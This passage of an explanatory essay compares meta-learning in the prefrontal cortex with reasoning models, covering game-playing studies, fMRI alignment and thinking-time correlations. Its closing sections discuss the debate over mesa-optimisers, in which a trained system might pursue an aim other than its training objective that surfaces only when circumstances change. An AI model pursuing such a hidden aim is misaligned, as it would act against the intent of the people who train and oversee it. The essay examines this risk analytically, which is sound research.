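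Some of the resemblance comes from the design, since Jensen and colleagues made rollouts follow paths and occur only when the network was stationary. They also note that a rat might stop replaying once it has replayed a successful path, which could influence the trend over successive replays. These recordings can't show that a replay caused the choice after it. Unlike people, the rats didn't pause for longer when home was further away, perhaps because they had to wait for the next reward anyway. Replay may also have functions other than planning. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After feedback, replay favoured paths that they had visited less in the recent past, which suggests that it was preserving memories.

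Jensen and colleagues' model removes the objection that a prefrontal inner loop always needs outside rewards to improve its next choice. But its outer loop learned the game very differently from people. The network needed millions of episodes, while people played well after reading the instructions and seeing a demonstration. Jensen and colleagues suspect that people already have a general method of planning and only have to learn the new rules, whereas the network had to learn both from scratch.

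### People and reasoning models in unfamiliar games

A reasoning model can also start a new game from written instructions. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families with 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The players saw coloured squares and had to discover what the objects did and how to win. The models received the same information as text, and their weights did not change. In the main condition, the models' context also contained all their earlier observations, moves and reasoning, and their instructions included general hints about games of this kind.

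Botos and colleagues counted how many steps each player needed to win a level for the first time, then measured the distance between each model's distribution of step counts and the human distribution. On their logarithmic scale, a distance of zero means the two distributions are identical.

| Player | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 |
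| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 |
| EMPA, which infers rules from a built-in list of possibilities | 0.49 |
| DDQN, conventional reinforcement learning | 3.07 |
| EfficientZero, reinforcement learning with a learned model of the game | 3.22 |

The last two had to change their weights to learn each game, so they needed far more steps. But step counts exist only for levels the player won, and people solved 75 per cent of levels, while the reasoning models solved 11 to 65 per cent. The conditions also differed. People had a minute on each level, whereas a model had a limited total number of steps and moved on only after two wins in a row.

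After a first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the reasoning models needed between 45 and 88. Botos and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models often repeated the exact route of their first win, even after writing down a shorter one. This repetition was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. A model that repeats its route in this way is using its history, but it is copying its earlier moves instead of using them to learn the rules.

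In one run that Botos and colleagues illustrate, DeepSeek V3.2 showed a pattern similar to that of Jensen and colleagues' network. The model wrote its longest reasoning at the start of an attempt and when it met a new kind of interaction, and much less during routine moves. A game responds to every move, as a lever does, so these results show that reasoning models can adapt to outside evidence in a new environment. They are weaker evidence of how well a model corrects its own mathematics. Botos and colleagues don't compare the reasoning models with their base models, so they can't attribute the adaptation to reinforcement.

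### What the brain scans matched

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Botos and colleagues gave each model the observations from a person's game and recorded its internal activity before it wrote anything. They then fitted a regression to predict the person's brain activity from the model's, and tested it on data they had held back.

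Reasoning models predicted brain activity about ten times as well as the reinforcement learners. In visual areas, the strongest had correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best reinforcement learner. Correlations this low are normal in this kind of work because fMRI signals are noisy. Copies of the reasoning models with random weights did much worse, so the match depended on something the models had learned. But random weights remove the effects of both pretraining and reinforcement training, so this control can't show how much each contributed.

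Botos and colleagues also checked whether the match with brain activity reflected learning or planning. The match stayed about the same when they removed the hints about how such games work or cut the history of observations to a tenth. The context contained none of the model's own reasoning. They conclude from the scans that people and models represent the current state of the game similarly, but they don't claim that the two learn or plan in similar ways. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, but another model played most like people.

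Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, used scans from the same 32 people and found that models with different training can match the brain equally well. They compared Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, with UI-TARS, which its developers had trained further on examples of operating software and playing games. They gave each model two prompts, one asking for an action first and the other for step-by-step analysis first. The average correlations across the whole cortex were 0.047 and 0.045, a difference well within chance.

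Oota and colleagues then measured how much each prompt added to the prediction beyond the other. For Qwen2.5-VL, the action prompt added 12.4 per cent of the explained variance and the reasoning prompt added 9.5 per cent. For UI-TARS, the figures were 25.6 and −8.2 per cent. The negative value means that including the reasoning prompt made predictions on new data worse. The two models therefore organised their information differently, although they matched the brain equally well overall. A second pair of models showed a similar contrast.

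The way researchers read out a model's activity can change the result. For Qwen3.5, Oota and colleagues found a correlation of 0.012 using the last token of the model's reasoning and 0.031 using its final answer. When they averaged over all of the reasoning, the correlation for reasoning rose from 0.012 to 0.036. The 0.012 figure alone would therefore be poor evidence that written reasoning is unlike human thought.

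### Why a shared representation doesn't show shared learning

Systems that learn in different ways can arrive at the same representation because the task requires it. Duan and colleagues trained some networks on levers by reward and trained others to imitate the Gittins index. To play well, both kinds have to keep track of the rewards each lever has given. A neuroscientist might find that both match a monkey's neurons, although one learned from reward and the other from examples. Similarly, any system that plays a video game well has to represent where the objects are, however it learned to play.

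A regression like the one in the fMRI studies tests whether a model's activity contains information that predicts the brain's, but not how the information got there or whether the model and the brain use it in the same way. To compare learning, researchers would have to track how the representations change as a player discovers a rule, then interfere with the process they think is responsible. Hattori and colleagues took the second step when they blocked synaptic strengthening in mice. A comparable experiment on a reasoning model could remove its failed attempts from the context to see whether later attempts get worse, then repeat the test on the base model.

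The same problem affects comparisons of thinking time. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought predicted how long people took on the same problems, with an average correlation of 0.57 within seven kinds of task and 0.97 between them. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe the dispute that followed. Critics objected that models write long answers even to trivial questions and that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that people and models ought rationally to distribute effort in similar ways, not that they use similar algorithms.

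Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The correlation between reasoning length and human response times hardly changed, which they take as evidence that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But on arithmetic the setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning either, and they acknowledge that a stable correlation means little in that case. They also found that harder arithmetic produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Any written method would produce some of this difference, because adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two.

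An earlier result that Hu and Wang cite is more relevant to the outer loop. Models trained to imitate the reasoning of a reinforcement-trained teacher had an average correlation with human response times of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. This suggests that reinforcement contributes to the correlation, but student models are usually smaller than their teachers, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference. Even if it is, the result concerns the length of a model's reasoning, not how the model responds to its mistakes.

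### The prefrontal theory as support for a training method

Developers have also begun to cite the prefrontal theory in support of their training methods. In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that people solve problems by first acquiring abstract strategies and then adapting them to particular cases. They cite Wang and colleagues (2018) for the claim that the prefrontal cortex implements meta-learning over abstract task structures.

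Their method first trains a model to imitate solutions that describe the steps with variable names and contain no calculations. It then trains the model by reinforcement on complete problems, with an extra reward for being confident in its calculations when the answer is right and a penalty for being confident when the answer is wrong. Across four models and two sets of school arithmetic problems, the method averaged 90.7 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for ordinary imitation followed by outcome reward.

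The citation can't support much of this. The 2018 paper proposes a theory and shows in simulations that its premises are sufficient, but it doesn't establish what the human prefrontal cortex does. Its two loops also don't correspond to Wang and Zhang's two training stages, which both change the weights and so belong to the outer loop. And the prefrontal network learned the structure of its tasks from reward on complete, concrete examples, without separate lessons in abstract strategy. If anything, that result supports the kind of training Wang and Zhang want to replace. The theory may have been a useful source of ideas, but the evidence for the method is its benchmark scores.

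### Whether a learning algorithm arose by itself

Matthew Botvinick, one of the researchers behind the prefrontal theory, later described in an interview how his group at DeepMind had arrived at it. They were training recurrent networks by reinforcement on series of related tasks, and noticed that the networks had acquired a second learning algorithm that nobody had designed. He said this tends to happen whenever a system with memory learns by reinforcement from related tasks.

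His account started a dispute among researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. It alarmed some who were already concerned about "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that run their own optimisation, possibly for a different objective from the one used in training. If such general conditions are enough to produce a learner inside a learner, and the brain is another example, then more capable AI systems may well contain one too.

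Critics replied that the result follows from elementary theory. The best policy for the levers has to depend on past payoffs, which the network receives as observations like any other. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it should surprise nobody that a trained network tries the levers and settles on the better one. The critics accepted calling this either learning or a policy that responds to what it has observed, but they objected to treating it as news about what AI systems will be like.

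Defenders of the alarmed reading pointed out that Botvinick's group and Duan and colleagues included experienced machine learning researchers, who had also described the result as a separate learning algorithm. They added that the networks do more than repeat the last successful choice. On one interpretation, the networks' activity stores the statistics that an ideal Bayesian learner would need. Behaviour alone can't settle what the network computes. Some saw the model-based choices in the two-step task as evidence of search, but an agent can make those choices without planning.

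The critics are right about the levers, but their argument is less decisive for reasoning models because, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, the best policy for a mathematics problem doesn't have to search. If a model learns to search on such problems, the reason must involve the limits of its knowledge or computation. Whether it learns to search is a question for experiments. A finding that a model's failed attempts improve its later ones on unfamiliar problems would be just as informative if it were called "conditional behaviour".

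An inner procedure does not necessarily have aims of its own. A network can adapt to a task without comparing possible actions against any internal objective, and a network that does compare them may be using the objective it was trained on. In most of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the network adapted in ways that earned more of the reward used in training, so these simulations give no sign of a different aim. Even the network's choices after a false dopamine signal are what one would expect from a misinformed agent seeking the usual reward.

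Those who worry about separate aims reply that successful training can't rule such aims out. Two objectives that lead to the same actions on every training task earn the same reward, and the difference appears only when circumstances change. Their standard example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things. Others answer that evolution takes many generations to correct its results, while dopamine can correct the prefrontal cortex within days, so a mismatch has less time to grow. This protection requires the outer loop to keep running with a correct signal, so it is absent once the weights are frozen, as they were in the tests of the prefrontal network.

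To find evidence of a separate aim, researchers would need to see a system competently pursue an objective other than the training reward when the two require different actions. Repeating a winning route in a video game isn't enough, because a model can do that by failing to adapt. Neither the lever experiments nor the gains of reasoning models on mathematics provide such a test.
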